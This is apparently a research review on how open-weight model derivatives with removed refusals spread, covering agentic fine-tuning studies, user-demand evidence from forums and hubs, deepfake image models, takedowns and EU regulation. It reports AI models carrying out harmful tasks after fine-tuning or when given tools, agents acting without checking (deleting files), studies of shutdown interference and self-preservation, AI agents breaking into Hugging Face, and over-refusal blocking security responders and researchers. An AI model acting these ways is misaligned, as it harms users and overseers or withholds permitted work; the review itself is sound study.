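SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the top three families, in that order, under every counting method it used. About 72% of the compressed or full-precision formats it observed used 4-bit weights. It found 201 computers, about one in 870, with a standard system prompt telling the model to drop its safeguards. This count is a minimum because many prompts weren't visible, and it excludes models whose makers had removed refusals from the weights.

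### What agentic training does to refusals

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested whether training on harmless agent tasks makes a model more likely to carry out harmful ones. They fine-tuned three open-weight models separately on examples of web browsing and of coding. They also fine-tuned two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash, on the coding examples. The harmful web tasks included illegal file sharing, and the harmful coding tasks involved running risky programs.

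The table gives the results before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and task type | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, coding | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
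| GLM-4-9B, coding | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coding | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, coding | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, coding | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

After fine-tuning, the models carried out more of the harmful tasks in all eight comparisons, but GLM and Qwen also refused slightly more often on the web tasks. The percentages are all multiples of 1/63, which suggests that the test had 63 tasks. If so, GLM refused one more task than before and Qwen refused six more.

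Qwen's results suggest that much of the rise in harmful actions came from greater competence. Before fine-tuning, it neither completed nor refused about 83% of the harmful web tasks, apparently because it tried them and failed. Afterwards that share was 30%. Llama's results look more like a loss of caution, because its refusals on the web tasks fell from 31.8% to 7.9%.

The exact figures for Llama are uncertain because Hahm and colleagues report two sets of results for the fine-tuned model. In the second, it carried out 76.2% of the harmful web tasks, not 61.9%, and refused none. The second set also gives 84.3% for harmless coding tasks, so the unchanged 71.8% in the table may be a misprint. Both sets show a large rise in harmful actions.

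These changes are transmission bias, not selection. But the same pattern appeared in five model families, which suggests that agentic training itself links competence with harmful actions. If users favour better agents, they will probably also spread models that carry out more harmful tasks, whether or not they care about refusals.

Hahm and colleagues found a partial remedy. Forcing the fine-tuned Llama to begin every response with "I can't" made it refuse all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. An automated search found better openings, which restored many refusals and reduced performance by only about 1.8%. However, the software adds these openings while the model is running and doesn't store them in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model or builds on it has to add them again.

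### Later experiments on agents

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), a follow-up study, suggests that the source of the training data matters. The researchers fine-tuned models on several kinds of tool-use data, including an ordinary dataset called ToolACE. All the fine-tunes lost similar amounts on general safety tests, but they differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents. Some of the data came from a model instructed to act harmfully, and deleting the harmful actions from those records did not remove the resulting misbehaviour. Without such an instruction, the outcome depended on which model had written the data. A hobbyist who trains on another model's agent records may therefore pass on some of its habits, good or bad.

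A model can also act on a request that it would refuse in conversation. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta (2026) gave five models the same requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that the models refused in chat, 10% to 52% still led to an unsafe action when tools were available. A weaker internal signal associated with refusal predicted unsafe actions fairly well (AUC 0.76 to 0.86). But strengthening the signal enough to stop nearly all unsafe actions also blocked harmless ones or made the output worse. Compliance rates from chat tests, such as Sokhansanj's, are therefore a poor guide to what the same models do as agents.

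Giving a model tools can make it refuse less often without any change to its weights. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. With tools, open-weight models failed to refuse 47.7% of harmful requests, up from 40.7% without them, and closed models 26.3%, up from 22.1%. If more people run existing models as agents, refusals will become rarer even if nobody releases new derivatives.

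### Acting before asking

Even a legitimate request can lead to harm if an agent acts too quickly. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used 144 simulated tasks, such as freeing space on a nearly full disk. A careful agent would find out which files matter before deleting any. Other models scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

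All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested were poor at looking for more information before acting, and typically acted at the first opportunity. This test may be the closest existing measure of whether models exceed their instructions, and its results suggest that the habit is already common in official releases. If nearly all models share it, users have few cautious ones to choose from, and there is little variation for popularity to select on.

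Plaut then trained four of the models to be safer, and afterwards trained them to be more helpful. He measured how much of the safety gain survived as

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

where S_safe is the safety score after safety training alone, S_help the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_both the score after one and then the other. With invented scores of 2.5, 1.0 and 2.26, persistence would be 1.26/1.5, or 84%, which is the figure he found. So a maker who trains a careful agent to be more helpful may keep most of its caution.

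Plaut points out that this doesn't contradict Hahm and colleagues, since they tested harmful requests and he mostly tested legitimate ones. He also did the caution training himself, just before the helpfulness training, so the result might not hold for safety training that a developer did long before.

He also found that safer models were less helpful across all his training set-ups, with a strong correlation (R² = 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect straight line). In the individual attempts he used as training data, the two scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01), so the tasks don't force a trade-off. An agent can usually do well on both by gathering information and offering the user clear options, but none of his trained models learned to do that consistently. Until someone produces a model that does, users who pick the most helpful agent will tend to get a less safe one.

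### Obedience and aims of the model's own

None of these results shows that a model has aims of its own. A model that carries out a harmful task is doing what its user asked, and one that deletes the wrong files may only be doing its task badly. To show an aim of its own, a model would have to keep pursuing an outcome its user didn't request, even when told to stop.

Removing refusals might even make a model easier to shut down, because an order to stop is also a request. A search found no study that tests this, and no comparison of refusal-removed models with their parents on seeking resources or exceeding instructions.

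Running two existing tests on a refusal-removed model and its parent would fill most of the gap. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent's work and provides a way to check whether the agent complied. It covers six situations that resemble real interruptions. It tested seven models, including the open-weight Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but all seven were developers' own releases. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests for instrumental behaviour, meaning actions that would help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources.

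The results could still be hard to interpret. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes earlier tests in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. A model might do that to keep running or because it puts the user's first instruction ahead of the second. In the study's own experiment, a small Qwen model had to choose between "KEEP" and "STOP" in invented shutdown scenarios. According to the paper, choosing "KEEP" does not demonstrate a motive or an intention to survive.

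*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and finds only weak evidence for it. In one, researchers put 16 models in crises where a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goals, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. In the other, the behaviour became much less common when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat to the model's values. Neither study tested subtler strategies, such as gathering resources or hiding abilities.

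Researchers could separate persistence from self-preservation by changing the task. If a model resists being stopped only while its work is unfinished, and complies when told that stopping takes priority over the task, persistence is the simpler explanation. If it also resists after finishing, it may have another aim. Users would rarely see this difference, so popularity could spread such an aim only if it came with behaviour they do see.

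### How capable the open-weight bases are

An agentic derivative's abilities depend largely on its base model. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated on 29 May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate that put the lag at around three months.

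The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The larger lag on the long attack might mean that open-weight models are worse at sustained independent work, but AISI treats that comparison as weaker evidence and could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they planned poorly.

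Refusals barely hindered these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro declined a few tasks, and AISI overcame these refusals by asking again. For this kind of work, a user willing to ask again would gain little from a version of the model without refusals. Price may matter more, since one long attack run cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Newer estimates put the lag near the top of AISI's range. On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking index, was 6 to 7 months behind. The tests differ, so this doesn't show that the gap has grown since July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest closed models. Models several months behind could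 still enable serious harm. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

Most hobbyists can't run models of that size. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year, so the community fine-tunes people run at home are probably more than four months behind.

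## Users and makers: requests, discussions and usage logs

Download counts don't show whether people chose a model for its size, price, writing style or lack of refusals. To find out, researchers have to read what people write about models, log how they use them, or see what they will pay for. Studies of all three kinds exist, but none covers a representative sample of the people who download derivatives.

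### Complaints on Hugging Face

Models on Hugging Face have discussion forums where users can post questions and complaints. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the forums of 38 popular models, 21 for text and 17 that also handle images or other media. They drew 331 threads at random from each group, labelled all 662 by topic and noted any explicit praise or dislike.

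Most people wrote because they couldn't get a model to work. Access and licensing came up 137 times, running or deploying the model 121 times, and fine-tuning 67 times. Bias and moderation came last of the 17 topics, with four mentions, only two of them about content moderation. Just 18 threads expressed a liking and 17 a dislike. Nearly all the praise was general, so it is weak evidence of which traits users value.

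The two threads about refusals, out of 662, are weak evidence that few users mind them. Nearly all the models were developers' own releases, and a user who dislikes their refusals can download a modified version without posting anything. Liu and colleagues also left out models whose forums were mostly political argument. One of these was a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the company Perplexity had trained to answer questions censored in China, and its users would have been unusually likely to discuss refusals.

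The most common complaint was about access. Meta makes people apply for permission before they download its Llama models, and some users reported waiting for days or being turned down without explanation. Community copies often don't require permission, so another reason some people download a refusal-removed Llama may be that it is available immediately, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

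### Reasons that users and makers give

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They used software to group 52,518 posts by topic, picked out heavily discussed threads from March 2023 to January 2025, and sorted the remarks in them by theme. Tinkering came up 284 times, cost 144 times, privacy 129 times, role-play 42 times and censorship 34 times.

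These numbers don't measure support, because the cost total includes remarks that hosted models are cheaper, and a few of the role-play remarks come from people who dislike role-play. The choice of threads also affected the numbers, because the researchers were mainly interested in openness, adoption and shared development. They selected one of the 363 posts their software had found about story-writing models.

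Many of the reasons apply to running any open-weight model at home. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (fragments of text) had cost $20 in electricity, while the cheapest hosted service would have charged $400. Others complained that a hosted model had changed without warning and broken their work. But Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, is exactly as private and stable on a laptop as its fine-tune Larch-Tales. Privacy and stability can explain why open-weight models are popular, but not why one derivative is more popular than another of the same size.

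Refusals can explain that. Members called the safety filters of closed models paternalistic, and one compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Lee and colleagues conclude that this attitude drives the popularity of "uncensored" fine-tunes, which members used for purposes including horror stories and erotic role-play. This is good evidence that some people choose such models because they don't refuse requests, but it doesn't show how many. The researchers did not link members' remarks to their downloads, and people who resent filters are probably more likely to join a forum about escaping them.

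Some users also want fewer refusals because they believe this makes a model more capable. One member wrote that uncensored models reason better. The earlier test of Qwen3.5-27B gives this little support, since the version without refusals scored lower. A mistaken belief can still raise downloads, so a trait may spread because users wrongly think it has a benefit.

Much less is known about makers. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) reports interviews with developers from 14 open language-model projects, who wanted to build communities of researchers and serve neglected languages such as Polish and Thai. These developers worked on organised projects, and their motives may have little in common with those of a hobbyist who removes refusals from a company's model. A search found no survey or interview study of hobbyists who make such models.

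### What OpenRouter's customers do

OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to hundreds of open-weight and closed models. Its logs record which models customers chose, regardless of the reasons they might give. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic in *State of AI*. They work for OpenRouter, which earns more when developers use many different models, or for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter.

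Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Role-play made up about 52% of that open-weight traffic, and programming 15% to 20%.

OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each, and the researchers did not read any conversations. The prompts came from customers who had agreed to have them classified in return for lower prices, and people with something to hide were presumably less likely to agree. The "role-play" label combined games, character dialogue and Google's category for adult content, so the share of sexual content is unknown. The logs also exclude everything that people run on their own computers, which is where many small community fine-tunes are used.

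Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players like open-weight models because these have fewer content filters. This may be true, but the logs would look the same if role-players wanted lower prices or livelier prose. Closed models, which keep their developers' safeguards in place, still handled 42% of role-play tokens in late 2025, down from about 70% in May.

Much of the role-play must have taken place on official releases rather than derivatives. DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens over the year, Qwen's 5.6 trillion and Meta's 4.0 trillion. Among the ten largest suppliers of open-weight models, the only one known mainly for derivatives was TNGTech, which merges DeepSeek models. Its models processed 1.1 trillion tokens.

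Role-play seems to be more common in use than in discussion. It accounts for about 3% of the remarks on openness and adoption that Lee and colleagues sorted, but for more than half of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter. Embarrassment could be one cause. However, the figures are shares of remarks and tokens, not of people. A person who role-plays every evening produces an enormous number of tokens and may never post on Reddit, and a single storytelling app can generate the traffic of thousands of users.

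The logs also show growing demand for agentic work. Programming rose from roughly 11% of all OpenRouter tokens in early 2025 to more than half late in the year, and models called tools more often. Closed models, especially Anthropic's Claude, handled most of the programming. Customers evidently wanted models that could finish long tasks, but not necessarily more independent ones.

### Sexual images and deepfakes on Civitai

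Civitai, a hub for image models, had about 3 million registered users in late 2024. It is a useful comparison because its downloads, upvotes and paid requests are public, and makers often state a model's purpose in its name or tags. The parallel with refusals is loose, because a language model that declines to write a sex scene could usually write one, while many image fine-tunes add something the original model never learned to draw.

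In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched Civitai and seven other hubs for image models advertised for uses that hub policies forbid or restrict. They found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately. About 76% were for sexual content, and 12 of the models had more than a million downloads each. Because they searched for 99 incriminating keywords, their figures can't show what share of all image models are advertised for such uses, or whether these models are more popular than others.

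Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, provide a better basis for comparison. By the end of 2024 they had found 34,439 Civitai models tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between them. They treated these as deepfake models, meaning models that produce realistic fake images of real people. They then labelled 15,349 variants of the Stable Diffusion and Flux image-model families on Civitai and Hugging Face, counting a model as sexual if its name advertised sexual content.

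If neither trait affected popularity, each type's share of downloads should roughly match its share of models.

| Type, family and hub | Share of models | Share of downloads | Share of likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 3.3% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Sexual, Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 4.6% | 9.3% | 2.9% |
| Sexual, Flux, Civitai | 5.3% | 12% | 9% |
| Sexual, Flux, Hugging Face | 3.4% | 12.6% | 8.6% |
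| Deepfake, Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 11% | 8.5% | 5.1% |
| Deepfake, Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 0.28% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| Deepfake, Flux, Civitai | 35% | 21% | 17% |
| Deepfake, Flux, Hugging Face | 14.5% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

In three of the four groups, sexual models' share of downloads was two to almost four times their share of models, and in the other the two shares were about equal. Deepfake models had a smaller share of downloads than of models in all four groups. Counting only models would therefore overestimate the appeal of the average deepfake model and underestimate that of the average sexual one. This is probably because a model of one actress interests only people who want pictures of her, while a general sexual model has a much larger audience.

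This is the strongest public evidence that a forbidden trait makes models popular, but it is only a correlation. Hawkins and colleagues did not match the models by age, maker or quality. They also dropped models with very few downloads, so the data leave out unpopular models of every type.

In seven of the eight rows, the share of likes is lower than the share of downloads. Users may be reluctant to approve of these models in public. The comparison is rough for Hugging Face, where download figures cover one month but likes accumulate for years. Civitai counts both over a model's lifetime, and the gap appears there too. Measuring popularity by likes would understate demand for this material.

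Money on the site can't have motivated many makers of deepfake models. Makers had received tips worth roughly $1,500 for all 34,439 celebrity models, or about four cents per model, yet one user had uploaded 975 of them. Some makers do earn money elsewhere. Wang and colleagues traced 668 models to a single campaign that advertised custom models for sale and had completed 914 commissions.

Paid requests are better evidence of what users want, because people write them before the model exists and so can't have been attracted by its high ranking, small file or famous maker. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 such requests, which Civitai calls bounties, from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% were for an adapter, which the buyer can reuse indefinitely, rather than a finished picture.

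About 48% of the requests were for explicit material, mostly sexual content but also graphic violence. The weekly share passed 50% in September 2024 and kept rising. The average payment was $6.00 for explicit requests and $5.30 for the rest. Ghosh and colleagues call these amounts noisy lower bounds, since some buyers also paid privately. Requests are also a biased measure of demand, because nobody pays for something that is already free on the hub.

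Ghosh and colleagues found 323 requests for images of real people, 289 of them women. They caution that a request doesn't show why someone wanted the images or how they used them, and that the explanations people offer are hard to check. When other users questioned one request, the poster replied that the pictures were of their wife.

Only 24 of the requests for real people were explicit, about 1% of all explicit requests. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that 864 of the sexual image models shared in a community on the anonymous forum 4chan, or 59.6%, depicted a specific person. That community exists to make fake nudes, so its members are not typical. But Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people, so its users had a reason not to mention that purpose in a request. These Civitai figures all predate May 2025, when the site banned all models of real people. *Video Deepfake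 Abuse* (2025) attributes the ban to pressure from regulators and payment processors.

### Legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals

10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications it found as malicious, but many people, including crime novelists, have legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses less. A nurse who asks how much of a drug is fatal needs the same information as a poisoner, and a model given only the question can't distinguish between them.

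The remarks about medicine that Lee and colleagues collected concern privacy. One member worked on a tool that lets patients talk to a model between therapy sessions, and ran it locally to keep their words confidential. An official release would work as well for this as a modified one, provided it did not refuse to respond to what patients said.

Researchers who study abuse also get needless refusals. Ghosh and colleagues tried to sort the Civitai requests by theme with OpenAI's models, but the models consistently refused prompts that contained very explicit images. For those requests, the researchers had to look for deepfakes using only the titles and descriptions.

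The most prominent case is from July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the company's security team first tried to analyse the attack with a closed model from a leading American developer, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face complained that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", which is plausible, because both need to examine malicious code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers to go through more than 17,000 logs of the attackers' activity. OpenAI concluded in its August 2026 incident report that the attackers were probably its own agents.

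Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." His company depends on open models. It also did not name the model that refused, so outsiders can't check whether different wording or special access would have solved the problem. Even so, this is unusually clear evidence of why the defenders switched. They tried the closed model first and changed when it refused, which matches the reason they gave.

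But GLM-5.2 was Z.ai's official release, and nobody had to remove its refusals first. The closed developer's server-side filters may explain part of the difference. Security teams in this position will add to the downloads of official open-weight models. They have a reason to choose a refusal-removed derivative only when the official release also refuses their requests.

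## Case reports: takedowns, licences and law after release

After someone publishes a model, the hub, the developer of the base model and the state can still act against it, but they cannot remove the copies people have already downloaded. They can mainly affect how easily new users find the model and whether makers keep building on it.

### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual content involving minors, sexual content created without explicit consent, and illegal content. *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes further bans on content that generates malicious code and on rewarding people for likes. Hugging Face can remove content or close accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

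ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* lists another power, unranking, which presumably means keeping a model online but out of the ranked lists. The model would lose the advantage of being visible, but people with a link could still download it. It should then keep many of its downloads if users want it for its behaviour, and lose most of them if it was popular because of its position. If Hugging Face published the dates when it unranked models, researchers could use them to distinguish these two kinds of popularity.

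Hugging Face seems to tolerate models whose refusals have been removed, since it lists thousands that are labelled as such. But it also requires users, before uploading a model, to "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Removing refusals arguably increases that risk, as the Combating Terrorism Center's pilot test suggests. It is unclear whether Hugging Face interprets this requirement as covering models with refusals removed.

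Hugging Face changed its terms after eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, raised concerns about its compliance with Australian rules. eSafety announced the change in November 2025, in a release also carried by Medianet (2025). If Hugging Face fails to act on a breach of the new terms, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) contains letters from 2025 in which GitHub disputed that the same rules applied to it. GitHub argued that it blocks files over 100 MiB and is therefore ill-suited to distributing models. eSafety replied that distributing models need only be one of a site's purposes, and that supporting code counts too. On that view, the rules could also apply to a site that hosts software for removing refusals.

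### Models that moved to another hub

When Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, its users worked together to archive them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they downloaded the models and reuploaded them to Hugging Face.

That July, a journalist sent Hugging Face links to some of these models, including one that produced sexual images of a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of the models, left others online, and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. The models clearly broke its rules, so uncertainty about the policy can't explain why so many stayed up. Hugging Face had promised in its 2023 post *Announcing our new Community Policy* to intervene in conflicts between users and repository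 authors only when necessary.

A model loses its popularity record when it moves to another hub, because the new repository starts with no downloads or likes. But someone had built a public search tool for the archive, so users could find the models without using Hugging Face's ranked lists.

### The account with 936 copies

One of the three accounts that made most of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs census later disappeared from Hugging Face. It had published 936 copies of models with refusals removed, 11% of all copies in the census. 10a Labs does not report who removed the account or why, so its owner may have closed it.

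According to 10a Labs, downstream copies of the models persist elsewhere, though the company doesn't count them. It cites the case as an example of why takedowns aimed at makers barely reduce supply. But the removed account compressed other people's models. The originals stayed in their makers' repositories, where anyone could compress them again.

The wider census is better evidence that removing one maker has little effect. More than a thousand accounts had made originals, and 61% of those accounts had made only one. The compressed copies are usually in other people's accounts, so taking down the original would leave the copies online.

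The accounts that compress models look easier to target than the makers, since three of them made about half the compressed copies. Removing all three would have taken down far more files than removing any three makers. It would also have hurt many users who had no interest in refusal-removed models, because one of the three compresses models of all kinds. A hub could avoid this by removing individual copies, but it would first have to identify them, and makers could make that harder by choosing less obvious names.

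The effect would also probably be temporary. Compressing a model takes little work, and at least 1,011 accounts had published copies of refusal-removed models. If the largest account closed, people could send their requests to another. Removing files from Hugging Face also would not delete the copies in Ollama's registry, which application developers mention more often.

So the two findings are compatible. Removing a few compressors could cause a large but perhaps brief disruption, while few people would notice the removal of a single maker. Researchers could estimate how long such a disruption would last by checking how quickly other accounts replaced the 936 copies, and whether total downloads of those models fell in the meantime.

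### Licences and recalls

A licence gives a developer legal grounds to object to a derivative, but it can't stop anyone from making one. Google's Gemma licence forbids some uses, but some makers of derivatives replace it with a looser one. To object, the developer has to find the derivative, which is harder when the uploader doesn't name the parent model, and then identify the uploader, who may be anonymous.

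No developer in the cases described here publicly enforced its licence against a derivative. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes the closest case, in which the hub enforced someone else's terms. A Hugging Face co-founder removed a model that imitated the Chinese president's voice, partly because the terms of some underlying software prohibited use for political purposes. The enforcement was inconsistent, since similar models of Joe Biden stayed online.

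Developers also can't recall a model. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's terms give all its users a perpetual, irrevocable licence to whatever others post in public repositories. A developer can delete its own page to stop downloads from there, but other people's copies remain. In a letter to GitHub, eSafety noted that the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that research had linked to child abuse material, might be gone from the site, but the same model, or one substantially the same, was still available there.

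Updates have a similar problem. The developer of a closed model can strengthen its refusals on the server for every user at once. If the developer of Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, publishes a more cautious version, Larch-Tales keeps its old weights unless the hobbyist retrains it from the new version. She has little reason to do so if her users like the old one, so whether better refusals spread depends on their popularity, as with any other trait.

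### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Under guidelines from July 2025, someone who fine-tunes a model generally becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional and says most fine-tunes will fall below the threshold.

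A rough calculation shows how far below. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so

computation ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

If the developer trained Larch's 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, the training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold for becoming a provider is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. The hobbyist trains on 5,000 stories of 2,000 tokens each, three times, for a total of 30 million tokens and about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. She would need roughly 170,000 times as many operations to become a provider. A graphics card that performed 100 trillion operations a second would finish her fine-tune in four hours but take 76 years to reach the threshold.

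If she doesn't know how much computation it took to train Larch, the guidelines provide substitute thresholds, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the substitute is a third of 10²³ operations, according to figures in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). That is still about 23,000 times what she used. For the largest models, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵.

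Editing a model's weights directly to remove refusals may involve no training, and ordinary quantization involves none. The threshold therefore measures effort, although a change that takes a few minutes can alter a model's refusals more than weeks of training on harmless text. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission can assess case by case what counts as a significant change, so the threshold isn't the only possible test.

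Even above the threshold, the maker of an ordinary fine-tune would only have to document the modification, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy. None of this requires keeping the model's refusals. Anyone modifying a systemic-risk model would also have to assess and reduce risks, but few hobbyists could afford that much training.

It is less clear who is responsible for a fine-tune below the threshold. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, infers that the original provider remains responsible unless the modifier puts the model on the market under their own name. Community makers normally publish under their own account names, so this exception could cover many of them. That would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's assurance that most modifiers have no provider duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's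 Court of Justice can settle the question.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers and order them to recall models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office expects to keep relying mainly on talks with companies. A recall would have the same weakness as a voluntary withdrawal, because the order would go to the provider and not to everyone with a copy.

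The Act has had little visible effect on Hugging Face so far. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched the cards of more than 4.2 million models, datasets and applications in September 2026 and found that 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the Act. Most of these cards claimed compliance or passed responsibility to users, usually without explaining how anyone would comply. One owner said it had withdrawn Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 partly to prepare for the Act.

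Users rarely police each other either. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions that alleged a violation, and one person started ten of them. The study counted only explicit mentions in English, so it may have missed makers who comply without saying so.

### American lawmakers

In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched researchers demonstrate models with their refusals removed. One of the members, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available such software was, according to WXXI News.

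In July, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face with questions about sexual deepfakes. Her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) concerns Spaces, applications that run in a web browser on Hugging Face's platform. She cites tests by the watchdog AI Forensics in which seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces undressed a woman in an image when given a six-word prompt. Of nearly 500 Spaces reviewed, about 3% showed signs of checking their output and none checked what users asked for.

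Hassan asked for answers by 20 August, but neither her letter nor the House demonstration placed a legal duty on hubs or makers. Hugging Face had reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible, and she asked it to explain why. The company has a chance to intervene in a Space, because people use it through the site, but not when someone runs a model on their own computer.

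The letter also contains unusually direct evidence of what users want. AI Forensics set up its own Spaces, without advertising them for sexual content, and 73% of the requests it received were sexual. More than 80% of those, and so more than half of all requests, were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor. These users may not have cared which model produced the images, but most would presumably have left a Space that blocked their requests.

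### Filtering the training data

Because nobody can take back a released model, some researchers try to make it less dangerous before release. Refusals are a weak safeguard because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model, and the alternative is to keep that knowledge out.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. The filtered models did much worse on questions about such threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after the main training.

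That is ten times as much text as in the storytelling example, so an ordinary fine-tune would be very unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident. A determined group could use a hundred times more and still stay well below the EU's threshold. The experiment doesn't show that a model would withstand that much training.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that appears in its prompt. An agent with a search tool might therefore look up what the model never learned, although the user would have to find a source that contains it.

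Filtering can limit how much selection increases useful answers to dangerous requests. Suppose that such an answer requires both willingness and knowledge, and that the two are independent. In an invented example, Larch complies with 20% of dangerous requests and knows the answer to 60% of them, so it gives a useful answer to 12%. A derivative that complies with 80% gives a useful answer to 48%. If filtering cuts the knowledge to 5%, Larch gives a useful answer to 1% and the derivative to 4%. Users can still prefer the derivative just as strongly, and refusals can become just as rare, but moving from Larch to the derivative raises useful answers by only 3 percentage points instead of 36.

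Filtering also removes variation. If no derivative of Larch has the filtered-out knowledge, popularity can't spread it within the family. Merging two derivatives won't supply it either, although distillation from an unfiltered model might. But users can move to another family, and the unfiltered models already on the hub will stay there. If filtered models turn out worse for legitimate biology, users could come to favour unfiltered families.

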